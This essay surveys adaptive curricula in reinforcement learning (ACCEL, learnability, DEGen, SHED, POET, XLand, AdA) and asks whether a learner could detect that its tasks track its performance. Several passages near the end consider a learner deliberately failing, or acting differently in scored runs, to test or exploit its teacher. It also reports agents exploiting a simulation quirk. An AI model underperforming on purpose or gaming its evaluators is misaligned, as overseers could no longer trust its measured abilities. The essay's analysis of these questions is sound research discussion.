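*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random edits to mazes with high scores. It starts from empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, and keeps the altered mazes that also score highly. It takes the idea of building on earlier tasks from evolutionary methods such as POET, which evolve a population of learners along with the tasks. On the paper's test mazes, ACCEL's learners averaged close to 100% when the best and worst quarters of results were left out, while those from prioritized level replay stayed below 80%.

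Both methods could leave a clue unrelated to difficulty. A learner trained on a fixed set of 1,000 mazes might see each one equally often. Under prioritized level replay, some mazes return more often than others, depending on how the learner did on them, and under ACCEL they also return slightly altered. A learner that remembered individual mazes could look for a link between its earlier results and which mazes returned. But it would find only a fixed formula, so both teachers are more like the thermostat than PAIRED's adversary is.

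In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) replaced the estimate of regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on a maze. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and is zero for impossible and mastered mazes. They reason that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so the product roughly measures expected improvement.

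With its default settings, their method, Sampling For Learnability, runs the current policy on 5,000 random mazes and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The learner then trains for 50 rounds on an even mix of these and new random mazes before the method selects again. Researchers now also use learnability to choose problems for language models.

### The trace in the success rate

A small model shows what a perfect version of this rule would look like from inside. Give the learner a skill s and each maze a difficulty d on the same scale, and suppose that

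p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

A learner with skill s solves a maze of difficulty d with probability p, which is one half when s = d. On a fixed set of mazes, d stays the same while s rises, so p climbs towards 1. A teacher that maximises p(1 − p) always chooses d = s, which keeps p at one half.

| Skill | Success on fixed mazes (difficulty 1) | Difficulty the teacher chooses | Success on those mazes |
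|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 4 | 50% |

The trace thus has two parts, tasks that get harder and a success rate that stays near the middle. From the success rate alone, the learner couldn't tell whether it was improving on ever harder mazes or had stopped learning on a fixed set. It also needs a separate sign of difficulty, such as the number of walls or the length of the route.

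A timetable written in advance can also make mazes harder, but it will keep the success rate near one half only if it happens to match the learner's pace. Suppose the difficulty rises by 1 each week. If the learner's skill starts level with the difficulty and rises by 1.2 a week, then after ten weeks the learner is 2 ahead and succeeds 88% of the time. If the skill rises by 0.8 a week, the learner is 2 behind and succeeds 12% of the time. A success rate that stays near one half for a long time, through both fast and slow learning, is therefore hard to explain with a timetable.

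A fixed set of mazes can also produce a steady 50% success rate if half of them are impossible. Learnability, p(1 − p), distinguishes the two cases. On the fixed set, a skilled learner always solves the possible mazes and never solves the others, so p(1 − p) is zero for every maze. Under the adaptive teacher, the learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails the same maze. The learner could notice this difference only by meeting the same maze several times and remembering the results.

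A teacher that used exact regret would produce a different pattern in the learner's success rate. If success earns 1 and failure 0, regardless of the number of steps, the regret on a solvable maze is 1 − p, where p is the learner's success rate on that maze. Regret is therefore highest on mazes where the learner always fails. Such a teacher would push the overall success rate towards zero, and the rate would recover only as the learner mastered each new batch. A learner that looked for a success rate near one half would not detect this teacher.

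### How well the scores follow the learner

In practice, the usual estimates of regret produced neither pattern. Rutherford and colleagues studied a simulated wheeled robot that uses laser distance readings to navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate from never solved to always solved, and compared each layout's scores with that rate. Positive value loss was only weakly related to learnability. A second common score, which subtracts the predicted return from the best return so far, was unrelated to learnability and slightly higher for layouts that the robot solved more often.

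They also measured the stored levels throughout training:

| Method and score | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Prioritized level replay, best return so far | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, best return so far | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling For Learnability, selected levels | 59% | 0.22 |

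The 50 levels with the highest scores also had low learnability, so the lower-scoring levels in the store were not the only problem. A learner under the first four teachers would have had much the same record as one that had reached its ceiling on a fixed set of tasks. Its tasks depended on its performance, because the scores did, but it could hardly have inferred this from its success rate. Only the last method came close to producing the trace in the model.

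The problem seems to be the estimates of regret, not regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues used 1 − p as the score and allowed only solvable layouts, the learners did about as well as those trained with Sampling For Learnability. Without that restriction the method did badly, because it favoured impossible layouts. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees little of its surroundings, was bad at predicting its own return. Both of the usual scores depend on that prediction.

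Bad predictions can also mislead a teacher in the opposite direction. In Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that prioritized level replay favoured complex tasks that the learner rarely solved. The learner also became much worse at predicting which attempts at those tasks would go well. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), who introduced the collection in *Kinetix*, had found in preliminary runs that neither prioritized level replay nor ACCEL did better than training on random tasks, and they chose Sampling For Learnability instead.

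Mead and colleagues later proposed a different estimate of regret, arguing that positive value loss measures the wrong kind of surprise because a hard maze mostly turns out worse than the learner predicted. Their score, maximised negative advantage, takes the highest return that seemed within reach over the next few steps and subtracts the return the learner's actual course seemed to offer by the end of those steps. It averages these shortfalls over the episode. The learner's predictions can be too high, so the program also sets the score to zero for any maze the learner has never solved.

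The change made a large difference on mazes where the learner had to fetch a key and unlock a door. With prioritized level replay, learners solved 3% of test attempts under positive value loss, 29% under the best-return score and 84% under the new one. Learners trained on random mazes solved 52%, and those trained with Sampling For Learnability solved 68%. The best-return score did better than the new one in a box-pushing puzzle. A better-trained learner is only indirect evidence that the tasks followed it more closely.

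### A maze that appears as the learner looks

All the teachers so far finish building a task before the learner starts it. In DEGen, the main method Mead and colleagues introduced, the maze starts out blank. Whenever the learner's 5-by-5 view contains blank squares, the teacher must fill each with floor, wall, goal, key or door before the learner can act again. The teacher is a network with a memory of the episode so far. The learner also has a memory, but it receives only completed views.

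The researchers had DEGen's teacher build each maze as the learner moves, to make the teacher easier to train. A teacher that builds a whole maze in advance gets one score at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of its many choices earned that score. DEGen's teacher gets rewards as the learner moves, and makes no choices about squares the learner never sees. DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. After training on locked-door mazes of 21 by 21 squares, its learners solved 80% of test attempts, compared with 43% for prioritized level replay and 31% for ACCEL, both with the new score. DEGen took about four times as much computing time.

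DEGen's world can respond to the learner between one step and the next, as promptly as the robot responded to the infants. Yet the learner may find this harder to detect than a slow change in difficulty. It doesn't experience the pause while the teacher works, and squares don't change once the teacher has filled them, so any maze it explores could have existed in full from the start. Filling squares only as they come into view also leaves no trace by itself. If the teacher filled each square at random, the learner's experience would have the same statistics as in a random maze drawn beforehand.

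The evidence would have to come from a link between where the learner looks and what it finds there. Suppose the first junction offers a left and a right turn, and the goal is equally likely to be on either side. In mazes drawn beforehand, a learner that picks a side at random would find the goal there in about 50 of 100 mazes. A teacher rewarded for the learner's regret might learn to put the goal on the other side, so that the learner found it on its chosen side in, say, only 30. This difference would be clear only to a learner that varied its choices. A learner that always turned left couldn't tell whether the teacher was avoiding its choice or the goal was usually on the right, just as Movellan's device learned nothing if it never made a sound or never stopped making them.

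Such a link would show that the maze depends on the learner's movements, but not that anything measures the learner's ability. DEGen's teacher also adjusts to the learner's ability, through the reward that changes its weights. However, this adjustment happens over many episodes and would appear, if at all, as a gradual change in the kind of maze.

### A teacher that sees test scores

*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes SHED, a method that gives the teacher much more information about the learner. Before training starts, SHED draws 10 to 15 test tasks at random across the range of possible settings and keeps them out of training. The teacher receives the learner's score on each test and chooses the settings of the next training task. The learner trains on that task and then retakes all the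 tests. The teacher's reward is the total improvement in the scores, minus a penalty if the learner improved much more on some tests than on others.

After 50 training tasks, an untrained learner takes the old one's place, while the teacher keeps what it has learned. The teacher trained on 50 learners in turn, or about 2,500 tasks. A second network supplemented this experience with synthetic examples of how a learner's scores might change after a given task. In a lunar-landing game, a walking task and a set of mazes, SHED's learners did better on unseen tasks than ACCEL's. The comparison favored SHED, though, because each learner received only about 1,000 updates, whereas the original ACCEL experiments with the walker used 30,000.

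SHED measures the learner more openly than the other methods do, but the learner may still have little sign of it. The tests don't change the learner's weights, so a policy that forgets each episode keeps nothing from them. A learner that remembered its episodes would see the same small group of test tasks return after every stretch of training, while the other tasks kept changing. It would miss these tests if it looked only for tasks that responded to its performance.

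The changing tasks would be hard to interpret too. The teacher is rewarded for improvement, which gives it no particular incentive to keep the success rate near one half. Each learner sees at most 50 training tasks, and to detect that they depend on its scores, it would have to relate each new task to its pattern of scores across ten or more tests. The teacher has also learned from earlier learners. A learner that developed much as they did would get well-matched tasks even from a teacher that ignored its scores and repeated a sequence that had worked before. Only a learner that developed unusually could expect to see the difference.

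## POET: tasks and learners that evolve together

Whereas SHED trains one teacher on a series of learners, POET keeps a population of up to 20 obstacle courses, each with its own learner, and has no teacher network. It creates new courses by altering copies of old ones. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Over a run, harder terrain follows each advance by the walkers, so the courses come to look like the product of an arms race. But new courses also have to pass a human-written test based on the walkers' scores.

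### How a new course enters the population

A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. The process starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. Every walker trains on its own course, and at intervals the program tries to add new ones:

1. It picks parents at random from the courses on which the resident walker scores at least 200.
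2. It makes up to 512 copies and moves some of each copy's settings up or down by a fixed step, such as 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width.
3. A copy of the parent course's walker attempts each new course. The program rejects the course as too hard if the score is below 50, and as too easy if it is above 300.
4. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's settings and those of the five most similar courses it has ever admitted.
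5. Working down the ranking, it tries out every walker in the population on the new course, both as it is and after one training step there. A copy of the best performer becomes the resident, provided its score also lies between 50 and 300.

When the population is full, POET removes the oldest courses and their walkers. Walkers also compete for courses already in the population. In each of three long runs, POET held about 19,000 of these contests, and a challenger replaced the course's current walker in about half of them.

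One agent had learned to shuffle along a flat course without standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then copied this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffler. After 3,000 rounds of training, the upright walker scored 349 on the flat course, compared with 309 for the original shuffler given the same training.

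### The results of 2019

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. On each course, the best of five attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed for success. These walkers typically learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, since there was no penalty for standing still but a 100-point penalty for falling.

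The researchers also built a direct path to each of 18 POET courses. Each path began on flat ground and moved the settings a step closer to the target whenever the walker scored 200. Each attempt had as much training as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. The direct paths often reached the easiest class of targets but failed on the two harder classes.

The comparison is biased towards POET, because the targets were courses it had already solved, and it never had to reach one chosen in advance. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), reports that the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation. The direct path was also an adaptive curriculum, since it moved on only after the walker succeeded, so responsiveness alone can't explain POET's advantage. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest class, which suggests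 that transfer mattered more.

### What a walker could notice

The walkers in these experiments could not detect anything about the curriculum, because their networks had no memory and received only 24 numbers at each moment. Ten of these were distance readings, and the rest were measurements of the walker's own body.

A walker with a memory would still find its situation confusing. The program stores each course's random seed, so the course is identical on every attempt. A walker that stays on its course therefore has a fixed set of one task. When the course has offspring, a copy of the walker may move to a new course while the original stays behind, so only the copy experiences a change of task.

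If each copy inherited its ancestor's memories, later copies could see that the choice of new courses depended on performance. Every move to a newly created course would begin with a score between 50 and 300. Suppose 60% of altered courses would give such a score anyway. If the program admitted courses regardless of score, the probability of ten such scores in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If it admitted only courses with scores in that range, ten in a row would be certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 165 in favour of a filter.

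That figure is too high, though, because only surviving walkers have a history to look back on. The best performer takes over each course, replacing any walker that does worse. A surviving walker would therefore find few hopeless courses in its ancestors' history even if the program had admitted courses at random. People make a similar mistake if they conclude from their ancestors' unbroken success at having children that something was protecting the family. But survival doesn't explain a lack of very easy new courses, so the upper limit of the band would give better evidence than the lower one.

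### Rivals in place of a task-setter

Prey animals face a task that gets harder as they improve. If gazelles become faster, the slowest cheetahs starve, the next generation of cheetahs is faster, and gazelles that were once safe no longer are. No one measures the gazelles to set their next challenge. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) cites such evolutionary arms races as the inspiration for a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The players learn by self-play, training against each other and improving together.

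One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with random walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders earn 1 point at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The players get no reward for touching the objects. At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and after another 10 million, the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the area.

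The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter by exploiting a quirk in how the simulation handled movement. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built the shelter.

The program drew the rooms and objects at random throughout, regardless of how either team was doing. Training used the players' rewards to adjust their weights, but it used no measurement to choose the next game. Only the rival team made the hiders' task harder. That team had its own goals, but it was inside the hiders' world and was trying to see the hiders, not assess or teach them.

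Self-play can also reproduce the trace that a learnability-based teacher leaves, without any task-setter. In a symmetrical game, a player that always meets an equally skilled copy of itself wins half the time, however good both become and however fast they improve. (Hide-and-seek is not symmetrical, so the two teams need not win equally often.)

Unlike PAIRED's protagonist, which never encounters the antagonist, a hider can see the seekers. If its shelters stop working just as the seekers start using ramps, the hider can attribute the change to them and has little reason to suppose that anything outside the arena is responsible. A walker in POET has no rival to which it could attribute a similar change.

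POET also differs from an arms race in what it rewards. In an arms race, one side benefits when the other fails, as a cheetah does when hunting a gazelle. A POET course can have offspring only after its walker has done well, much as a flower sets seed only if an insect reaches its nectar. Wang and colleagues give the example of the giraffe and the high leaves it eats, a solution and a problem that both evolved. Researchers use the language of co-evolution loosely, and Jiang applies it even to ACCEL's edited mazes, where a formula determines which edits are kept.

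### Somebody chose the score band

If rivals can keep a learner at the edge of its ability, tasks that keep pace with the learner are weak evidence of an observer. One reply is that neither experiment was really blind, because people set both up. In POET, they chose the limits of 50 and 300, the kinds of obstacle and the size of each mutation. Baker and colleagues chose a reward for staying out of sight, and their arms race depended on settings the players could not see. Fewer stages appeared when the rooms varied less, and training never converged when each update drew on too little experience.

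The reply is right about how the experiments came about, but it helps the learner only if those choices left traces in its tasks. Hide-and-seek has some conspicuous ones. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and a player that strays too far from the arena loses 10 points. A hider that knew something about animals might find the delay suspicious, since predators don't wait for their prey to get ready, but one that had known only this game would see nothing unusual in it.

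POET's mutation rules leave weaker evidence in the courses. Stumps and gaps have maximum sizes, and their settings change in equal steps. POET draws the actual gap sizes on each course at random from a range, so a walker would have to measure many gaps on many courses to find the steps. Even then, it might mistake the limits and steps for laws of nature, which also contain limits and regular intervals.

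These marks suggest at most that somebody made the world, and they are no better evidence of tracking in an adaptive curriculum than in a fixed one. A fixed set of courses from the same generator would have the same obstacles and size limits, and the seekers would stand still at the start however well the hiders played.

The score band is different because it connects a designer's choice to the learner's performance. Its lower limit has a natural counterpart, since animals that cannot cope with a new habitat leave no descendants there. The upper limit is harder to match in nature, because animals that reach an island without predators flourish, and nothing removes the island for being too easy. POET's mutations can lower obstacles as well as raise them, so the program should regularly produce easy courses. If a line of walkers never met a new easy course, something would seem to be discarding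 those courses, which makes more sense if the aim is for the walkers to improve.

This clue also has limits. The band applies only to new courses, so a walker that takes over an old one may score above 300 at once. The upper limit is a constant in a program that runs for about ten days without anyone choosing a course, so at best it would be evidence of a purpose somebody had before the run began. Difficulty can also rise without such a limit. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method whose mazes became more complex even though it kept any maze that at least one solver could solve, and any solver that could solve at least one maze.

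### Levels written by a language model

The content of a POET course is weak evidence of its origin, because random changes to five kinds of obstacle don't form a lesson. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a language model to write levels instead. The learner plays Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through a series of floors.

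In each cycle, the program selects an earlier level that the learner solves at least half the time, favouring those with high learnability. The language model receives a description of that level, along with the learner's success rates on it and in the original game. It writes a diagnosis, describes a new level and turns the description into code that sets the map, the player's starting equipment, some of the rules and the goal. It is instructed to make one main change at a time.

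In level 112, the learner has to make iron armour and go down to the next floor. It starts with the iron and coal it needs, near a crafting table and a furnace. After the learner did well, the language model wrote level 143, which has the same aim but no table, furnace, iron or coal. The learner gets five pieces of wood and five of stone, and has to find the ore and build the workstations itself. In level 532, the language model gave it one piece of iron so that it would have to choose a sword over a pickaxe before meeting the gnomes below.

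Average success on the training levels stayed near one half. The learner's final score in the original game was 48.55, and the best rival method's was 41.59. The learner also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games, while no rival method defeated any.

A blind process could also take help away after success. Animals that are good at finding food use it up, so their next search is harder. But depletion wouldn't remove a furnace and leave the stone to build another. That change makes sense as a lesson, and a learner that already understood teaching could recognise it as one.

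The human ideas in the levels can be separated from the tracking of the learner. Mitsides and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model saw neither the earlier level nor any success rates. It still chose a skill for each level to teach and provided suitable starting equipment, but it did not adapt the levels to the learner, whose final score fell to 41.12. A learner in that version could have found signs of a designer in individual levels. To find out whether the designer was tracking its progress, it would have had to compare levels and check whether help disappeared after it succeeded.

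The language model comes closer to being an observer than anything in POET. It is outside the learner's world, reads measurements of the learner and acts on them for a purpose, though people set that purpose in its instructions. It also writes a different kind of level when the learner has not learned from an earlier one, which POET's score band cannot do.

The rewards may be the clearest sign that the learner is being measured. Completing a level's goal earns a bonus of twice the learner's recent average return in the original game, subject to a minimum. If that average rises from 20 to 40, the bonus rises from 40 to 80, and if the learner gets worse, the bonus shrinks. A fixed schedule would not respond to performance this way, and it is hard to think of a natural process that would base the reward for one task on results in another. The learner also spends a fifth of its training in the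 original game, which gives it an unchanging standard for comparison. But its memory covers only 128 steps, so it could hardly connect the bonus in one level with its results in earlier games.

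## XLand: generated games and agents with memory

An agent may not notice that its tasks are being matched to its ability, even if its memory is much longer than the Craftax learner's. In 2023, the AI company DeepMind described AdA, an agent trained in an expanded version of XLand, a space of simulated games that DeepMind had introduced in 2021. AdA remembers about four minutes of play and uses them to work out unfamiliar tasks. A program matches those tasks to AdA's ability, but it also clears AdA's memory before each new task, so AdA never observes the matching.

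### Worlds, games and co-players

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each XLand task from a world, a game and up to two co-players. The world is a walled landscape of floors and ramps, with cubes, spheres and pyramids that players can carry. The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A player earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is met, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The co-players are other trained networks or simple policies that stand still or act at random.

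The agent receives its goal as an input, along with its view and some information about any object it is holding. A single network can therefore play many different games without having to guess what a new task requires. The agent does not receive its score, but the researchers could tell from the network's activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether the agent was currently earning reward. The network had evidently learned to infer this from what the agent saw.

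This agent would have had trouble noticing a link between its results and its tasks. The goal entered its network only after the recurrent part, which carries information from one step to the next. Even within one episode, the agent's memory held no direct record of its task or of how many points it had earned.

### Ten runs to decide whether a task is worth learning

Most random XLand tasks are too hard or too easy for a given agent to learn much from. Stooke and colleagues therefore used a filter, which they call dynamic task generation. A generator proposes a task, and the agent plays it ten times. A control policy that acts at random also plays it ten times. The task enters training only if all three of these conditions hold:

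1. The agent seldom gets a high score, so the task is not too easy.
2. The agent usually beats the control policy by a set margin, so the task is not too hard.
3. The control policy does badly, so the task takes more than luck.

The paper's example thresholds include one that requires the agent to beat the control policy by at least 2 points in all ten runs and another that rejects any task on which the agent ever scores above 450. Together they would admit only tasks on which all ten of the agent's scores lay between 2 and 450, out of a possible 900.

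Movellan's contingency detector tests whether something is responding to the infant. The filter reverses the roles and tests whether the agent's behaviour affects its score.

From the third round of training onwards, the accepted tasks came to involve stronger co-players, more competitive goals and fewer alternative ways to score. These features changed because the agent's results changed; the filter doesn't measure the features directly. An agent that noticed the stronger opponents could attribute the extra difficulty to them, much as a hider could attribute it to the seekers.

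The worlds also reflected a different learner's progress. To collect varied landscapes, the researchers had first trained a separate agent to find one object while a program kept altering its worlds. A new world joined that agent's training set if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 runs but fewer than half. The researchers saved worlds from every stage of this process and later used them in no particular order. An XLand agent might correctly infer that something had fitted its worlds to a learner's ability, but it would be wrong to assume that the learner was itself. The control infants were in a similar position when their robot replayed responses it had originally made to another child.

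### A curriculum that follows a lineage

Thresholds that suit a beginner can hold back a more skilled agent, so Stooke and colleagues let the thresholds change during training. They used population-based training, in which several agents train at once, each with its own weights, thresholds and stock of tasks. Every 100 million steps, the program compared the agents on tasks kept out of training. If one agent did at least as well as another on several measures and more than 1% better overall, the program could replace the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its thresholds and tasks. It then changed some of the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying or dividing the required margin over random play by 1.2.

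Suppose agent A overtakes agent B. B's weights disappear, along with any trace they held of B's tasks. A continues as two copies, which share a past but have slightly different filters. The curriculum has therefore followed a lineage of weights, and there may be no single learner present throughout. An agent that survived would also find its history hard to interpret, because its filter could change in response to another agent's results on tests that were not part of its own training, and it never played against the other agents in its population.

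With its thresholds fixed, the filter is like the thermostat. Population-based training would settle on different thresholds if their effects changed, so the filter and the training together come closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. But natural selection adjusts to effects in much the same way, so this is a weak reason to call the combination an observer.

The researchers repeated the whole process for five generations. For its first four billion steps, each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Imitation passes on how the older agent behaves, but it doesn't necessarily pass on any trace of the order in which that agent encountered its tasks.

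DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that the project used about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed. This training covered 3.4 million tasks, with an average of 65 episodes per task. The final agent scored at least one point on every generated test task that a person could do. In a separate comparison, removing dynamic task generation lowered a measure of performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%, while removing population-based training lowered it by about 20%.

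The agent's memory seems to have lasted only one episode. Stooke and colleagues reset the network's internal state to simulate a fresh start, which suggests that episodes normally began with a reset. If so, those 850 years could affect a given two minutes of play only through the weights.

### AdA's repeated attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) made memory much more useful by adding rules that the agent, AdA, may have to discover. For example, a rule can make certain objects vanish when they meet, and others may appear in their place. In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule produces the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA has to experiment to find out which rule is which.

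AdA therefore gets a series of attempts at the same task, as the learner in *RL²* did. In the main training runs, a series had one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA's memory carries over until the series ends. (Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of the usage in *RL²*.) The memory covers 1,800 steps, just enough for six attempts of the maximum length. AdA also receives its latest reward as an input, along with the time and the number of attempts remaining, so it has a much better record of its results than the 2021 agent had.

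This memory lets AdA learn without any change to its weights. It did better on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks when it had more attempts. On most of the 30 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, its scores rose over successive attempts at least as steeply as those of human players.

The researchers tried two ways of matching tasks to AdA's ability, and both worked much better than choosing tasks at random. One was a filter like the 2021 version, but with a control policy that does nothing. AdA and the control policy each play ten runs of a candidate task, with one attempt per run. The filter rejects the task if AdA earns reward for at least 40% of the time in more than five of its runs. It also rejects tasks where the control policy does well, AdA's scores barely vary, or AdA's scores are too close to the control policy's. An accepted task supplies 30 series of attempts for training.

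The final agents trained with prioritized level replay, which stored 1,000 tasks with high estimated regret. Bauer and colleagues based the estimate only on AdA's last attempt, because its earlier errors may just reflect exploration. The teacher therefore measures how well AdA performs after it has had a chance to adapt.

### What AdA remembers when its tasks change

The timing of these processes determines what AdA could notice:

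| Stage | AdA's memory | The task | The teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| During an attempt | Records what AdA sees, does and earns | Stays the same | Leaves the task alone |
| Between attempts | Carries over | Returns to its starting state | Leaves the task alone |
| After the last attempt | Goes back to empty | May change | Chooses what AdA plays next |
| While the filter tests a candidate | Passes nothing on to later training | Is the candidate | Scores AdA's runs |
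| Over billions of steps | Covers only the current series | Tends to become more complex | Keeps matching tasks to AdA's results |

Within a series, AdA's scores rise because it is learning about a task that stays the same. Everything that responds to its actions is part of that task, such as two objects that vanish when AdA brings them together. The teacher responds between series, when AdA no longer remembers what it did, so AdA can become very good at learning from the consequences of its actions without ever seeing the teacher respond to them. Its weights might keep some trace of how the tasks changed, but AdA has no memory of its earlier results to compare with those changes.

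The human players in the same study could remember one task when they moved on to the next. Because the researchers couldn't reset a player's memory, they didn't have anyone repeat a task with a different number of attempts. They had also assigned each player an order for the 30 test tasks, so a player's results didn't affect which task came next. If harder tasks had followed good results, a player might have noticed. AdA's tasks did depend on its results, but it couldn't remember those results when it moved on to a new task.

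### Making the dependence visible

An obvious change would be to let AdA keep its memory when the task changes. In a further experiment, Bauer and colleagues extended the memory to 7,200 steps and trained agents on series of up to 24 attempts. The same memory could instead hold one full-length attempt at each of 24 different tasks, along with the resulting rewards.

Under the existing curriculum, however, even 24 tasks would reveal very little. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and 7,200 steps is less than a ten-millionth of that. The store of tasks would hardly change in that time, so AdA's experience would look like draws from a fixed set.

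The do-nothing filter creates another difficulty because it relies on separate runs that AdA doesn't remember. Copies of AdA play those runs with the same weights but separate memories. If AdA deliberately failed ten training tasks in a row to see what would happen, the next task would be no easier unless the copies had also failed in their runs. To test this teacher, AdA would therefore have to behave differently in the runs that the teacher scores and still remember doing so when the next task arrived.

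A teacher would be much easier to detect if it reacted to results that AdA still remembered. Suppose the teacher chose each task based on the previous two results, and AdA kept its memory through 24 tasks. AdA could repeatedly see tasks become easier after failures and harder after successes. It could also fail on purpose and watch what followed, much as Baby-9 seemed to test the robot by falling silent.

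AdA would still need a reason to use this information, and having it available is not enough. AdA receives the number of attempts remaining, yet its scores on the first attempt were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. It apparently didn't explore more when it had more time. Likewise, the extension to 7,200 steps, which worked by keeping only a sample of the steps, did not improve performance unless training also included longer series of attempts. (Storing more of the recent steps in full did help, even without longer series.)

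AdA's training counts rewards from later attempts in the same series, so the agent can gain by exploring first and scoring later. If training also counted rewards from later tasks, a learner might do better by failing now to get easier tasks afterwards. A learner that did this would have learned the teacher's rule, at least well enough to exploit it. Its behavior would be good evidence that its tasks depend on its results, but no evidence of an observer, since the same strategy would work on a teacher that was only a few lines of code.

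### Newer agents and what they keep

Agents built on language models can have both a memory of earlier work and tasks that adjust to their ability. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the simulated environments in which such agents are trained and tested. It describes environments that adjust the difficulty of tasks as the agent improves, and agents that improve by storing and reusing experience. The survey covers these separately, the first under the evolution of environments and the second under the evolution of agents. An agent with this kind of memory, in an environment that adjusts difficulty, could compare its earlier results with the tasks that came next.

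Two other systems from 2026 each have only half of this combination. The Craftax learner's levels depend on its success rates, but its memory is less than a tenth as long as AdA's. The dark-room learners of Wang, Xue and colleagues kept their memory through several changes of layout, but those changes apparently didn't depend on the learners' performance.

A language-model agent could combine the two without a new kind of memory. Whether it could then notice its curriculum adapting would depend partly on how much of its context its developers keep from one task to the next.

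## Curricula driven by learning progress

In the adaptive curricula discussed so far, something other than the learner sets the tasks. But a learner can also record its own errors and choose the activities in which its errors are decreasing. Its tasks will then adapt to its performance even though nothing outside it is choosing them. So a learner that notices its tasks adapting to its performance must consider that it may be choosing them itself.

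### Progress instead of difficulty

Learning progress is the recent rate of change of a learner's performance or prediction error on a kind of task. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as the improvement that more practice would bring:

learning progress = success rate after k more episodes − success rate now

Most methods estimate future improvement from recent improvement, measured as the current success rate minus the rate k episodes ago. For a learner that makes predictions, the equivalent is the earlier average error minus the recent one.

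Suppose a robot can spend its time on three activities, and in each it tries to predict what it will sense next.

| Activity | Average error earlier | Average error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Watching static on a screen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot that sought out large prediction errors would watch static forever, because static never becomes predictable. If it sought out learning progress instead, it would push a ball until its errors stopped falling, then look for something else. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives a more dangerous example of seeking errors, a robot that keeps running fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

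Learning progress is closely related to learnability, p(1 − p). In the earlier model of a maze-solver, where the success rate p depends on skill minus difficulty, a small gain in skill raises p by about p(1 − p) times that gain. Progress is therefore fastest on mazes the learner solves half the time, and a teacher using either score would choose the same mazes.

The two scores differ when success depends on luck. A learner wins a coin-flipping game half the time however long it practises, so the game has the highest possible learnability but no learning progress. Matthews and colleagues therefore restrict Sampling For Learnability to tasks with deterministic physics. If a learner were stuck at 50% on some kind of task, a teacher that used learnability would keep assigning it, while one that used learning progress would stop.

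How well learning progress filters out noise depends on how it is calculated. Many methods use absolute learning progress, which ignores the sign, so that the learner also returns to tasks it is forgetting. Averaging many results before comparing them cancels most of the luck, but comparing single attempts and then averaging the absolute differences does not. If a learner is guessing coin flips, for example, two attempts differ in success half the time, so the average difference is 0.5 even though the learner has learned nothing. For any task with a constant success rate p, the average is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the task's learnability.

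### A robot that chooses its own activities

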